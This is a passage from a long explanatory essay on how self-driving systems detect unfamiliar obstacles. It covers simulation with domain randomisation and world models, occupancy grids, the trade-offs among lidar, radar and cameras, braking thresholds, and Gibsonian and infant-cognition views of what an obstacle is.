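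The best version for the Rubik's cube was trained on about 13,000 years of simulated practice. In two of ten trials, it completed a sequence of moves as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube, and in six it got at least halfway. The version with hand-set ranges never got halfway. These successes depended on sensors inside the cube that measured how its faces were turned. When cameras were used for this instead, the hand never completed the sequence.

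Randomisation made an even bigger difference to the network that interpreted the camera pictures. It raised the network's error in judging the cube's orientation from 4 to 6.5 degrees in simulation, but cut it from 129 to 7.8 degrees in reality.

The hand could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a plush giraffe, although it had not trained for any of this. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the training worlds were too varied for the network to memorise a solution for each, so it learned to work out what kind of world it was in as it went along. When they wiped the network's short-term memory partway through a simulated trial, it slowed down and then recovered, which fits this explanation. If they are right, enough variety could stop a large network from memorising every exception, as one might in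 the example of the signs.

Domain randomisation has become one method among many. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists it alongside better sensor models, scenes reconstructed from driving logs and crash reports, and content from generative AI. Domain randomisation also still requires a reasonably accurate simulator. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains, engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it, so that the randomised ranges will include the real system's properties.

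### Learning to avoid cars from cubes

*ROADS*, a project by Pouyanfar, Saleem and colleagues at a Volkswagen research laboratory in California, provides probably the best direct evidence that a system can learn about obstacles from varied training data. The simulated training road contained only cubes, cylinders and spheres of random sizes, colours and patterns, with no cars or people. Some objects stood still and others moved along the lanes. The ground, road surface, light and shadows also changed from scene to scene. Volunteers steered around the objects as in a computer game, and a network learned to predict their next ten steering angles from a single picture. The speed was fixed, so the network could swerve but not brake.

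The researchers then tested it in more realistic simulated worlds that contained cars. In 20 minutes, a network trained without randomisation hit things 16 times and left the road 11 times, while the network trained with randomisation hit things five times and never left the road.

Varying only the colours and textures of the objects reduced the collisions from 16 to six. But varying only the shadows raised them to 23, and varying only the road surface raised them to 20, because the network confused objects with patterns on the road. Varying the road surface did help the car stay on the road, so added variety can make a system worse at avoiding obstacles even if it helps with another task.

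They also showed the network real photographs and counted how often it predicted a correct path. On KITTI, a public collection of driving footage, randomisation raised the share of correct predictions from 12% to 73%. On pictures taken around the company's campus, it raised the share from 19% to 58%.

That is impressive for a network trained only on simple shapes, but it still chose a wrong path in more than a quarter of the KITTI pictures. The researchers did not use it to drive a real car, and their test on individual photographs was not closed-loop.

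### Generated worlds

Cubes are easy to make, but they don't look or move like animals. To add an elephant to a conventional simulator, an artist has to model and animate it. Generated simulation avoids most of that work. It uses a world model, a network trained on video to predict how a scene will look next, given how it looks now and what the viewer does. The driving software receives the generated sensor readings and steers or brakes in response, and the world model then generates the next readings to match. Engineers can therefore run closed-loop tests of events that nobody has recorded.

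Waymo adapted its version for driving from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The adapted model generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the roads and traffic, or turn someone's dashcam video into a simulated drive. They can also simulate what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had acted differently.

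Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian in a T. rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Other scenes show a tornado, the car driving out of a fire, and furniture floating in a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million on real roads.

Other companies use related methods. Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer, for example, can make the output of an ordinary simulator look photographic.

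Waymo's announcement shows that a world model can produce such scenes, but it gives no figures on whether they improve the company's driving. The accuracy of the simulated sensor readings is also uncertain. A world model can learn from many videos of elephants but probably very few lidar recordings of them, so it has to infer an elephant's lidar readings from video and from the lidar readings of other things. Waymo's cars also carry radar, which the announcement doesn't list among the model's outputs.

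### Who chooses what to vary

One objection to all of these methods is that someone still has to think of the event. Waymo's engineers can ask for an elephant because they have thought of one. They can also retrain a system on events it has failed to handle, but that doesn't prevent the first failure.

Supporters can reply that engineers don't need to foresee every obstacle. A system shown hundreds of different things is meant to learn what they share, so that it can handle things it hasn't seen. The networks that ignored unfamiliar groceries and steered around cars after training on cubes are evidence that this can work.

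But engineers still need to know how obstacles can differ, even if they don't need to list them all. Tobin's network worked with new clutter only if its training data had included clutter. Volvo had thought of kangaroos years before its tests, but it apparently hadn't anticipated how a hop would affect the distance estimate.

World models should help make training data more varied, because the videos they learn from contain many kinds of movement that no engineer would think to list. But a driving system will still train only on the scenes that engineers or their programs request. If every request is for an animal walking across the road, the scenes will include many species but no hopping animals.

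### Simulated and real kangaroos

Soon after the news about Volvo in 2017, Danny Atsmon, chief executive of the driving-simulation company Cognata, suggested simulating kangaroos. In WardsAuto's *Autonomous-Driving Simulation Tackles Kangaroo Issue*, he wrote that simulation could meet such challenges "more efficiently and less expensively than physical road-testing", though he had a commercial interest in the idea. He also mentioned flocks of seagulls in Boston, which had confused self-driving cars previously tested in Singapore.

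Atsmon argued that simulated tests are more accurate than real ones because a simulator has the "ground truth", meaning the exact position of every object. The simulator can therefore label every picture correctly at almost no cost, but correct labels don't help much if the simulated kangaroo doesn't move like a real one. VASA's *Kangaroo Confusion Blights Self-Driving Cars* (2018) quotes Volvo's Martin Magnusson as saying that the company needed to calibrate its technology on "real kangaroos in their natural environment".

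Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi, of Deakin University in Australia, combined the two approaches in *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* (2018). They used motion capture to record real kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, then applied the movements to 3D models. They put the models into four simulated road scenes, in which kangaroos might stand behind a tree and then suddenly hop across the road. From these scenes they generated 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour, and added noise to imitate the flaws of real sensors.

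They trained a detector on part of this collection and tested it on the rest, as well as on about 250 real depth images. Scores rose with the number of kangaroos found and fell with false alarms. The detector scored 92.1% on simulated images and 86.2% on real ones. A version with fewer layers scored 89.3% on simulated images but only 54.7% on real ones, so the simulated scores were almost no help in predicting how badly the smaller network would do on real images.

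The study shows that a detector trained on simulated kangaroos can find real ones, but it leaves much of Volvo's problem unsolved. The real images came from a Kinect, a games console sensor with a range of only a few metres. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs to detect the animal from much farther away. Depth images also already contain the distance, so a hop can't produce the error that Pickett described. And the researchers needed recordings of live kangaroos to make the simulated ones move properly, so simulation expanded their real data but still depended on it.

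### How well simulated results carry over

Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between a simulated drive and the corresponding real one. In *LiDARsim*, Manivasagam (2020) blamed the large gap between real sensor data and the output of simulators such as CARLA on the simulators' hand-made objects and simplified physics.

More recent work tries to find out which parts of a simulation cause the trouble. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four ways of testing the same kind of driving system:

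- Software-in-the-loop tests simulate everything, including the car.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop tests use a real car but give it simulated surroundings.
- Mixed-reality tests add virtual objects to what a real car senses on a real track.
- Real-world tests use a real car and real objects.

The researchers examined separately how the car carries out commands, what it perceives and how it behaves as a result. Software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests oversimplified important aspects of movement and sensing. Mixed reality made the sensing more realistic while keeping the test safe. Some failures appeared in one type of test but not another, and the researchers traced these differences to particular parts of the gap between test conditions and real driving.

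Tests in a simulator can miss faults that a real vehicle would have, or show faults that it would not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* warns of "false confidence" when a simulator is easier than the real world and so fails to expose faults. It also notes that failures in simulation may carry over only partially to a real vehicle. Missed faults are more serious because they can kill someone, while false ones waste engineers' time. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that results from Fail2Drive apply directly to real roads.

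Mixed reality would suit the kangaroo problem well, because engineers could test a real car without live kangaroos. They would still have to simulate the hop accurately, and the virtual animal would produce no radar echo unless they simulated the echo as well.

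## The view that obstacles should be measured, not recognised

A car that must recognise an obstacle before it brakes can still fail on an unfamiliar one, however varied its training data. Some engineers would rather take recognition out of the decision. They argue that if a car can measure that the space ahead is filled, it doesn't need to be able to identify a kangaroo.

### Stanley's height test

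In 2005, a robot car called Stanley showed how well this idea could work. A Stanford University team had built it by fitting a Volkswagen Touareg with sensors and computers. It won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a 132-mile driverless race that the US military's research agency organised in the Mojave Desert. The year before, no entrant had completed more than 5% of the course. The organisers revealed the 2005 route only two hours before the start, so nobody could train a car on it.

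*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. Five laser range finders on the roof pointed down at the ground ahead, each at a different angle. The software turned every reading into a point with a position and a height, and sorted the points into a grid of ground cells. If two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres, the software marked the cell as an obstacle. It marked a cell as drivable if the cell had readings but no such pair, and as unknown if it had no readings. A boulder, a fence post and a kangaroo would all have counted as obstacles, because the software tested for height differences and had no list of obstacle types.

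The simple version of this test worked badly. To calculate a point's height, the software had to know the car's position and tilt. The lasers pointed up to 30 metres ahead, and at that distance a half-degree error in tilt moves a point up or down by about 26 centimetres, which is more than the threshold. If two lasers swept the same patch of flat ground at slightly different times, the error could change in between. The two readings then gave different heights, and the software marked an obstacle that did not exist. In the team's reference data, this happened to 12.6% of the ground known to be drivable. Some of these false obstacles were big enough to force Stanley off the road.

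Equipment that measured the pose more accurately would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team noticed that the height errors grew with the time between two readings, so they instead modelled the error as random drift whose variance is proportional to that time. Four times the delay therefore means twice the typical error. They replaced the fixed test with a probabilistic one that accounted for the uncertainty in each height difference. A big difference between two nearly simultaneous readings is strong evidence of an obstacle, but the same difference between readings further apart in time may just be drift.

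The team tuned the settings with data from a human driving only over clear ground. They labelled the ground the car had covered as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, even though most of each strip was clear. A program then adjusted one setting at a time and kept the changes that helped. On separate test data, the false alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, or one part in 50,000. (*Robo-Race Winner Got Smart* (2005) reported this as one in 50,000 objects, but the team had measured ground.) The share of the side strips that Stanley marked as obstacles barely changed, falling from 22.6% to 22.0%. Because the strips were mostly clear, this share isn't a detection rate, but it would probably have fallen further if the correction had hidden many real obstacles.

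So Stanley did learn from data, but it learned how far to trust its measurements and not what obstacles look like.

Stanley also had a camera, which it used only to help set its speed. The lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres away, which was enough for driving at 25 miles an hour, but the team wanted to reach 35. The software took a patch of ground that the lasers had found drivable, learned its colours, and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. It never used the camera to steer, because ground can change colour without being blocked. If the software found no clear path within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on the lasers.

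The desert suited this method. There were no pedestrians, and when one robot caught up with another, the organisers paused the slower one so that the faster one could pass it while it was stationary. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs roughly 70 metres to react and stop, about three times the range of Stanley's lasers.

### Occupancy grids

Stanley's map was a kind of occupancy grid, a record of which parts of space are filled but not of what fills them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* traces the idea to a problem with cheap sonar. Hans Moravec's robotics lab there was using sensors that Polaroid had developed to focus cameras. They measured distance, but each beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo from two metres away could have come from anywhere on an arc about a metre long.

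The lab's solution "mapped locations rather than objects". Its program divided the floor into cells and kept a running score of how likely each was to be filled. An echo slightly raised the score of every cell along the arc and strongly lowered the scores of the cells between the robot and the arc, because the sound had passed through them. Echoes from other positions corrected the mistakes. A robot with a ring of 24 sonars always seemed to cross the lab safely, although the obstacles differed from run to run. Moravec and his colleague Alberto Elfes described the method in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, whose maps mark space as probably filled, probably empty or unknown.

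Robots still use a version of this score, which the University of Washington's *Mapping*, a set of lecture slides, derives from probability theory. Each cell stores the log-odds L that it is filled, where L = log(P / (1 − P)) and P is the probability. Even odds give an L of 0. After each reading, the software calculates

new L = old L + log(p / (1 − p)) − L₀

Here p is the probability that the cell is filled, judging from this reading alone, and L₀ is the log-odds before any readings. Since p already includes L₀, the formula subtracts it to avoid counting it twice. The software converts L back to a probability by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), as *Occupancy Grid Mapping* shows.

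Suppose a cell starts at even odds, so that L and L₀ are both 0, and three readings each give a probability of 0.7. Each reading adds log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.847. Together, the three weak readings raise L to 2.54, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.54)), or about 0.93. A fourth reading of 0.3 would subtract 0.847 and bring the probability down to 0.84.

This arithmetic treats the readings as independent. If one smear of dirt on the sensor caused all three, the probability should still be about 0.7. The arithmetic also assumes that the robot knows its own position, and Stanley detected false obstacles when that assumption failed. Finally, it assumes that nothing moves. When a kangaroo leaves a cell that had reached 0.93, it takes three readings of 0.3 just to return the cell to even odds, so a car has to discount old evidence quickly.

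### Occupancy networks

Sonar and lidar produce distances, which software can put straight into a grid. A car that has only cameras needs a trained network, called an occupancy network, to fill in the grid. The news site Teslarati reported that in 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who then led the software for Tesla's Autopilot driver aid, called occupancy networks the company's "approach to solve general obstacle detection". According to the review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024), Tesla's 2022 presentation prompted a wave of research.

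In a typical design, the first part of the network extracts features such as edges and textures from the camera images. The next part projects them into a three-dimensional volume around the car. The last part predicts whether each small block of that volume, called a voxel, is filled, and usually what fills it. Researchers often take the correct answers for training from lidar recordings, so the network learns to predict from camera images what a lidar would have measured.

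The review considers this promising for obstacles in the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together happen fairly often. A network with a fixed list of types can still include a label for space occupied by an object of unknown type. *Occ3D* (2023), a collection of driving scenes for testing such networks, uses this label for objects such as a dustbin, a shopping cart and a flying banner.

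But a network trained to predict occupancy is still limited by its training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard networks tend to label unfamiliar objects as familiar ones. The researchers added a way to flag unfamiliar voxels and tested it on street scenes with 26 kinds of strange object inserted. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, it scored 65.5% on one set of scenes and 47.9% on another. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports considerably better results and shows the earlier system labelling clothing as a cyclist.

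If the aim is only to measure space, mistaking clothing for a cyclist is a tolerable error, because the voxel is still filled and the car should still stop. Reporting clear ground that isn't there is much worse. *OneOcc* (2025), a study of walking robots, gives an example from a rainy dusk among dense vegetation, a combination that was extremely rare in training. Two standard camera networks reported large areas of road and pavement in front of and beside the robot, presumably because they had learned that road usually lies ahead. Such a network estimates what fills the space, and that estimate can be wrong in the same way as an attempt to identify an animal.

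### What each sensor measures

How much of the job is really measurement depends on the sensor.

| Sensor | What it measures directly | What software must work out | Common difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, brightness, colour | Distance, size, speed | Glare, darkness, dirty lenses |
| Lidar | Direction and distance | Type of object | Spray, fog, snow, very reflective signs |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the car | Detailed shape, often height | Coarse detail |

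Lidar comes closest to measuring obstacles without having to recognise them. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Miller points out in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that lidar and radar detect physical objects whatever they look like and however rarely the car has encountered them. A kangaroo's hopping would not distort a lidar's distance reading, because the calculation doesn't use the position of the animal's feet.

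Cameras can estimate distance by comparing images from different positions, but the estimates quickly become less accurate as distance grows. Suppose an object 20 metres away appears 20 pixels apart in the images from two cameras. The gap is inversely proportional to distance, so at 80 metres it is only five pixels. A one-pixel error could therefore put an object at 21 metres instead of 20, or at 100 instead of 80. Networks improve on this by using other cues, such as the usual size of a car or where an object touches the ground. However, they learn these cues from training data, and the ground cue may have misled Volvo's system.

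Radar works in almost any weather, but conventional radar captures little detail. Shimon Solodkin of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, conceded in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025) that radar is less precise than cameras at detecting small objects or telling pedestrians from other obstacles. A stationary vehicle under a bridge is especially hard to detect. If both are 100 metres ahead and the bridge is five metres up, their directions differ by less than three degrees, and neither is moving. If the radar can't separate them, engineers have to choose between braking for bridges and ignoring some stopped cars. AEE Mobility's *Mobileye* reports that the company's newer imaging radar has finer vertical resolution to deal with this case.

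### The dispute over cameras alone

Waymo (2026) combines cameras, lidar and radar in its latest robotaxi. The cameras read signs and traffic lights. Short-range lidars measure distances to centimetre accuracy, for instance around pedestrians and opening car doors. The radar measures distance and speed in rain and snow. Waymo argues that lidar and radar can still detect the car's surroundings when the cameras' view is poor. But it had to redesign its lidar to cope with heavy road spray and avoid distorted readings near highly reflective signs, so even direct measurements need a lot of interpretation.

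Tesla relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car should be able to drive with cameras and a neural network. Contrary Research quotes Musk repeating in early 2025 that "humans drive without shooting lasers out of their eyes". In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, said that a car needs excellent vision in any case because people designed roads for human vision. He also called lidar a crutch that gave engineers a false sense of progress.

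Cost was another reason. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo may have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added about $2,000 to a car. Tesla could therefore put far more cars on the road and collect more unusual events to train on. This argument has weakened as lidar has become cheaper. Miller puts the price of an early model at about $75,000 in 2007 and that of automotive ones at around $500 by 2020.

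Miller also writes that Tesla quietly put radar back into its cars in late 2023. That conflicts with Elluswamy's more recent description of the driving system, which CEO Interviews summarises as using only cameras, with no radar, lidar or detailed maps. In early 2026 Elluswamy also said that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were running without a safety driver.

Human drivers show that vision can be enough to avoid an unfamiliar obstacle, but not that a network trained on today's data can do it. Drivers also usually slow down when they can't make something out in the glare. Miller's evidence against cameras is also weaker than it looks. It includes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white trailers that their vision systems had failed to detect against a bright sky. But Tesla removed radar from its cars only in 2021 and 2022, so those cars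 presumably had it, and it didn't prevent the crashes. Comparing the two companies' crash rates won't isolate the effect of the sensors, because their cars also differ in software, maps and operating areas.

Lidar does not guarantee that a car will respond to an obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues found in *Fail2Drive* that a lidar-equipped model could ignore obstacles in plain view. The case for lidar is that it provides good measurements, but the rest of the system still has to use them.

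### Harmless shapes and flat hazards

Even perfect measurements would not be enough for a car to decide how to respond to an obstacle. Steam from a manhole, tall grass and a drifting plastic bag all fill space, but a car can usually drive through them. A car that stops for every cloud of steam in a narrow street will block traffic. *Occ3D* gives a flying banner and a shopping cart the same label, filled and unknown, though a sensible driver would treat them differently.

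The opposite error, classifying an obstacle as drivable, is more dangerous. Wet concrete is as flat as dry concrete, and a flooded road is flatter than most dry ones. If the lasers get any readings from the surface, a test for height differences will classify it as drivable. The depth of the water matters most, but the sensor measures only the surface.

A thin chain across a driveway has a raised shape, but a grid can still mark the space it occupies as empty. Suppose ten laser beams pass through a cell, and one hits the chain while nine miss it. If the hit counts as a reading of 0.7 and each miss as 0.3, the log-odds change by 0.847 × (1 − 9), or −6.8. Starting from even odds, the probability that the cell is filled drops to about 0.1%. The laser detected the chain, but the averaging that removes stray echoes removed it too. Finer cells and special rules for thin objects help, but someone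 has to anticipate thin objects first. Chains, gates and water have all led to recalls of driverless-car software.

A driver also has to predict what objects will do, which measuring their current state doesn't show. A kangaroo standing beside the road isn't an obstacle until it jumps into the road. A car that has measured only the kangaroo's shape can't tell it from a bush, so it would either slow down for every bush or not slow down for the kangaroo.

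Elluswamy makes a related argument for Tesla's current system, in which one network turns camera images into driving actions. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his argument that driving is full of small judgements, such as whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, or whether an animal means to cross. Tesla wants the network to learn these from human drivers. A map of filled space doesn't answer either question, but a network that learns the answers from examples can again fail in situations that nobody recorded.

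### Missed obstacles and needless braking

Because measurements are uncertain, engineers have to decide how sure a car must be before it brakes. Let p be the probability that something in the lane really needs a stop, M the harm of hitting it and B the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B / (B + M)

If a collision is 99 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever p is above 1%. Even with this low threshold, the car would not brake for the chain in the example. But a cell hidden behind a parked van may start with p at 50%, so a car that applied the rule to every unseen cell would hardly move.

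Even a tiny false alarm rate produces a lot of needless braking if a car makes ten independent decisions a second. At Stanley's original rate of 12.6%, the car would brake needlessly more than once a second. At the improved rate of 0.002%, it would still do so about 0.7 times an hour. If it met an unfamiliar obstacle once in a thousand hours, that would be about 720 false alarms for every real obstacle. Stanley's rates refer to ground, not decisions, so these figures show only the scale of the problem.

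Volvo's rule that the system must identify an object before reacting reduces false alarms, but it also means the system will not respond to some real obstacles.

Adding sensors does not remove the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. Two independent sensors might each miss 1% of obstacles and raise one false alarm every 1,000 kilometres. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only one obstacle in 10,000 but has two false alarms every 1,000 kilometres. If it brakes only when both agree, it has almost no false alarms but misses about 2% of obstacles, twice as many as with one sensor.

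A better measurement can reduce both kinds of error, though. Stanley's team found the cause of its false alarms and corrected for it, which cut them by a factor of 6,300 and hardly changed how much of the side strips Stanley marked. This worked far better than raising the 15-centimetre threshold would have. Mobileye's finer radar is meant to do the same for bridges and stopped cars.

### Geometry beneath recognition

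Few developers now propose that cars drive by geometry alone. More often, they propose keeping recognition for ordinary driving and adding measurement beneath it as a safety layer, so that the car can stop for a solid object even if the recognition software can't identify it.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one way of doing this. The company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each set of sensors produces its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye describes the camera system as the "backbone" of the finished car and the radar and lidar system as a back-up. This is nearly the reverse of Stanley, which used lasers to choose its path and a camera only to help set its speed.

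Mobileye argues that separate systems are also easier to test. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Engineers can confirm each system's failure rate by driving, but they could hardly confirm the joint rate directly. The argument depends heavily on the failures being independent. If just 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy snow, the joint rate rises a hundredfold, to about one in a million hours. The two systems may also share a planner that responds wrongly to their output.

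With such a layer, recognition software has the narrower but still critical job of identifying filled space that the car can safely ignore, such as steam or a plastic bag. The car will still stop if the network mistakes an unfamiliar object for a cyclist, but it may not if the network mistakes a concrete block for a bag. Engineers could therefore demand much stronger evidence for the few harmless classes than for the rest. The layer would then protect a car well against kangaroos, sofas and playground slides, which are solid and stand well above the road. It would give almost no protection against deep water or wet concrete, which the car would still have to recognise as dangerous.

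## The view that these systems lack the concept of an obstacle

A car that only measures whether the space ahead is filled will stop for steam and drive into deep water. Some researchers think it makes both mistakes because it has no concept of an obstacle. On this view, longer lists of objects and more precise measurements won't be enough, because whether something is an obstacle doesn't depend on the object alone.

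### A thing, a body and a path

"Obstacle" describes a relation between a thing, a body that has to get past it, and the body's intended path. A branch hanging 2.5 metres above the road blocks a lorry but not a car. A van parked in the left lane becomes an obstacle to a car in the right lane only when the car's driver decides to move left. Roughly, a thing is an obstacle if the body would reach it by following the path and could not continue without harm.

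A rule based only on an object's type cannot determine whether the object is an obstacle. If vans block the car's path in half the scenes that contain one, "brake for vans" and "ignore vans" are each wrong half the time. Driving systems with object lists avoid that mistake by comparing each object's position with the route, but they can do so only for objects on the list.

The modest version of the claim is that a network trained on narrow data may learn a shortcut, such as the sign rule, and never learn the relation. The strong version is that a learner that matches patterns can't acquire the relation from any data. Nobody has proved the strong version, and the Volkswagen network learned to steer around cars by practising on cubes and spheres, which is some evidence against it.

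Whether its surroundings block a body depends on how it moves as well as on its size. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026) analyses one car entering one parking bay. If the driver can shuffle back and forth without limit, the car can stay half a metre from everything around it whether it goes in forwards or backwards. If the driver may switch between forward and reverse only once, backing in can still leave at least 44 centimetres, but driving in nose first can leave no more than about 17. With that limit, a driver who wants 25 centimetres to spare can back in but can't drive in nose first, although the car and the bay are the same.

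### The field of safe travel

Psychologists described driving in these terms long before driverless cars existed. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, called the space open to a driver the "field of safe travel". Shavit quotes their definition, "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". The field resembles a tongue of clear road ahead of the car, and an obstacle of any kind cuts into it. It exists whether or not the driver is aware of it, and driving skill consists largely of seeing it accurately.

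Gibson and Crooks used the ratio of the depth of this field to the shortest distance in which the car can stop. If a car at 60 kilometres an hour needs 37 metres to stop, a kangaroo 40 metres ahead reduces the ratio to about 1.1, and the driver should already be braking. If the software places a hopping kangaroo at 62 metres, as in the earlier example, it calculates a ratio of about 1.7, a comfortable margin. Gibson and Crooks also thought that drivers keep the ratio constant, so better brakes wouldn't make driving safer, because drivers would learn that they could stop sooner and leave less room.

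Later researchers have tried to quantify the field. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, placed obstacles at 77 positions on a simulated straight road and measured how drivers responded. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, Johnson, Engström and Victor of Waymo turned the idea into a calculation of whether a driver still has a collision-free way out, given what the driver's vehicle can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do. Engineers can therefore write down much of the relation, so a network doesn't have to discover it. The calculation still requires information about what is on the road and how it may move.

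### Seeing what a thing allows

James Gibson later extended the idea from roads to everything an animal meets. *The Meaningful Environment*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, defines an obstacle as "an animal-sized object that affords collision and possible injury". It lists walls, cliff edges and the margins of water separately, as other things that prevent an animal from walking further, though a driver has to avoid these as well as obstacles.

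An affordance is what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a horse, so support depends on both the surface and the animal. Gibson argues in *The Theory of Affordances* that perceiving an affordance does not require classifying the object. A person can see that a stone could be used as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, whatever they call it. Volvo's animal detector worked in almost the opposite way, because it had to identify an object first.

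Gibson also described how an animal could detect a coming collision without identifying anything. As the animal approaches a surface, the surface's image expands faster and faster, which he called looming. Some geometry shows how useful this is. An object of width w at distance d fills an angle of about w/d. If the distance shrinks at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

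time to contact = (w/d) ÷ (wv/d²) = d/v

The width cancels out, and the observer doesn't need to know the distance d or the speed v separately. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour will reach an object 40 metres away in 1.4 seconds, and the object's image is growing by about 70% a second whether it is a moose or a sofa. This method doesn't assume that a kangaroo's feet are on the road, so a hop would not cause that error, though it could still disturb the estimate if the kangaroo's outline changed as it jumped.

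Gibson's work only partly supports the view that cars need a concept of an obstacle. It supports the claim that "obstacle" is a relation, but Gibson believed that animals pick up affordances directly from the light reaching their eyes, so an engineer could also read his work as a case for better measurement.

### What infants expect of solid things

If people have a general concept of an obstacle, it should appear before they know many kinds of object. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) reports the best-known test of this. Babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that they don't understand that the objects still exist. The 1985 experiment didn't require babies to search, only to look.

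Each of 21 babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, typically until the baby's looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events. In one, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped when it reached it, after 120 degrees. In the other, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box. The babies looked longer at the full swing, although babies who simply preferred novelty should have looked longer at the shorter, unfamiliar one. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000.

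Another 22 babies saw the box to one side, where the screen could not hit it, and they showed no overall preference. The two versions used the same box and the same movements, and the main difference was whether the box was in the way. The experiment therefore tests whether babies grasp that one object is in another's way, as well as what they understand about hidden objects. The control result was not entirely clear, because babies who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials.

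Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a simpler explanation. Babies often prefer something familiar until they have finished taking it in, and only then turn to what is new. Let L be the usual looking time, S the effect of a change in the screen's movement, B the effect of the box appearing, and P the effect of impossibility. The two events in the original study should then produce

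impossible event: L − S + B + P

possible event: L + S + B − P

The difference is 2P − 2S. Babies would look longer at the impossible event if impossibility surprised them (P above zero) or if they still preferred the familiar swing (S below zero), so the original pair of events can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bogartz and colleagues therefore varied what babies saw before the test. In their first experiment, with 36 babies, a model without P fitted the looking times well. In their second, with 52 babies, those who had seen the full swing only three times looked longer at the impossible event. Those who had seen it seven times looked slightly longer at the possible one, but that difference could have been chance.

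The defenders' best evidence comes from the trials in which the box stood to one side. If a preference for the familiar swing explained everything, babies should have looked longer at it in those trials too, but overall they didn't. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, also cite experiments with no familiar event. In one, babies of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in mid-air and it didn't fall. In a repeat of the screen study with younger babies, only those who had tired of the swing showed the effect, which is the reverse of what the familiarity explanation predicts.

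The debate has since widened to the whole method. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues against relying on it because the scenes contain too many features for researchers to know which ones a baby is responding to. Margoni and colleagues accept that critics can always invent another low-level explanation, but find many of them far-fetched. Baillargeon helped create the method she is defending, but that doesn't weaken the control data.

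Other evidence comes from how babies and rats move, rather than how long babies look. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes work by Eleanor Gibson, who showed three-month-olds either a surface or a window with the same outline moving towards them. The babies pulled their heads back from the surface but leaned towards the window to see through it. Rats raised in darkness avoided an apparent drop the first time they saw one. It remains disputed whether five-month-olds hold a principle about solid objects, but these simpler reactions show that a young animal can respond sensibly to surfaces and drops before it has learned about many kinds of object.

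### What the critics think is missing

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) applied the infant research to AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argued that people build causal models of the world, while the networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. Children have early "start-up software" for physics and for other people's minds, and learn new tasks quickly because they build on it. The paper's main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The network they discussed did far worse than the human player, despite having about 924 hours of play to the human's two.

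That comparison is out of date, because in 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched typical human scores across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The paper's point about changing goals has held up better. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or for exactly 100 points, while a network trained to maximise the score would have to be retrained. A new goal changes the path, so it also changes what counts as an obstacle.

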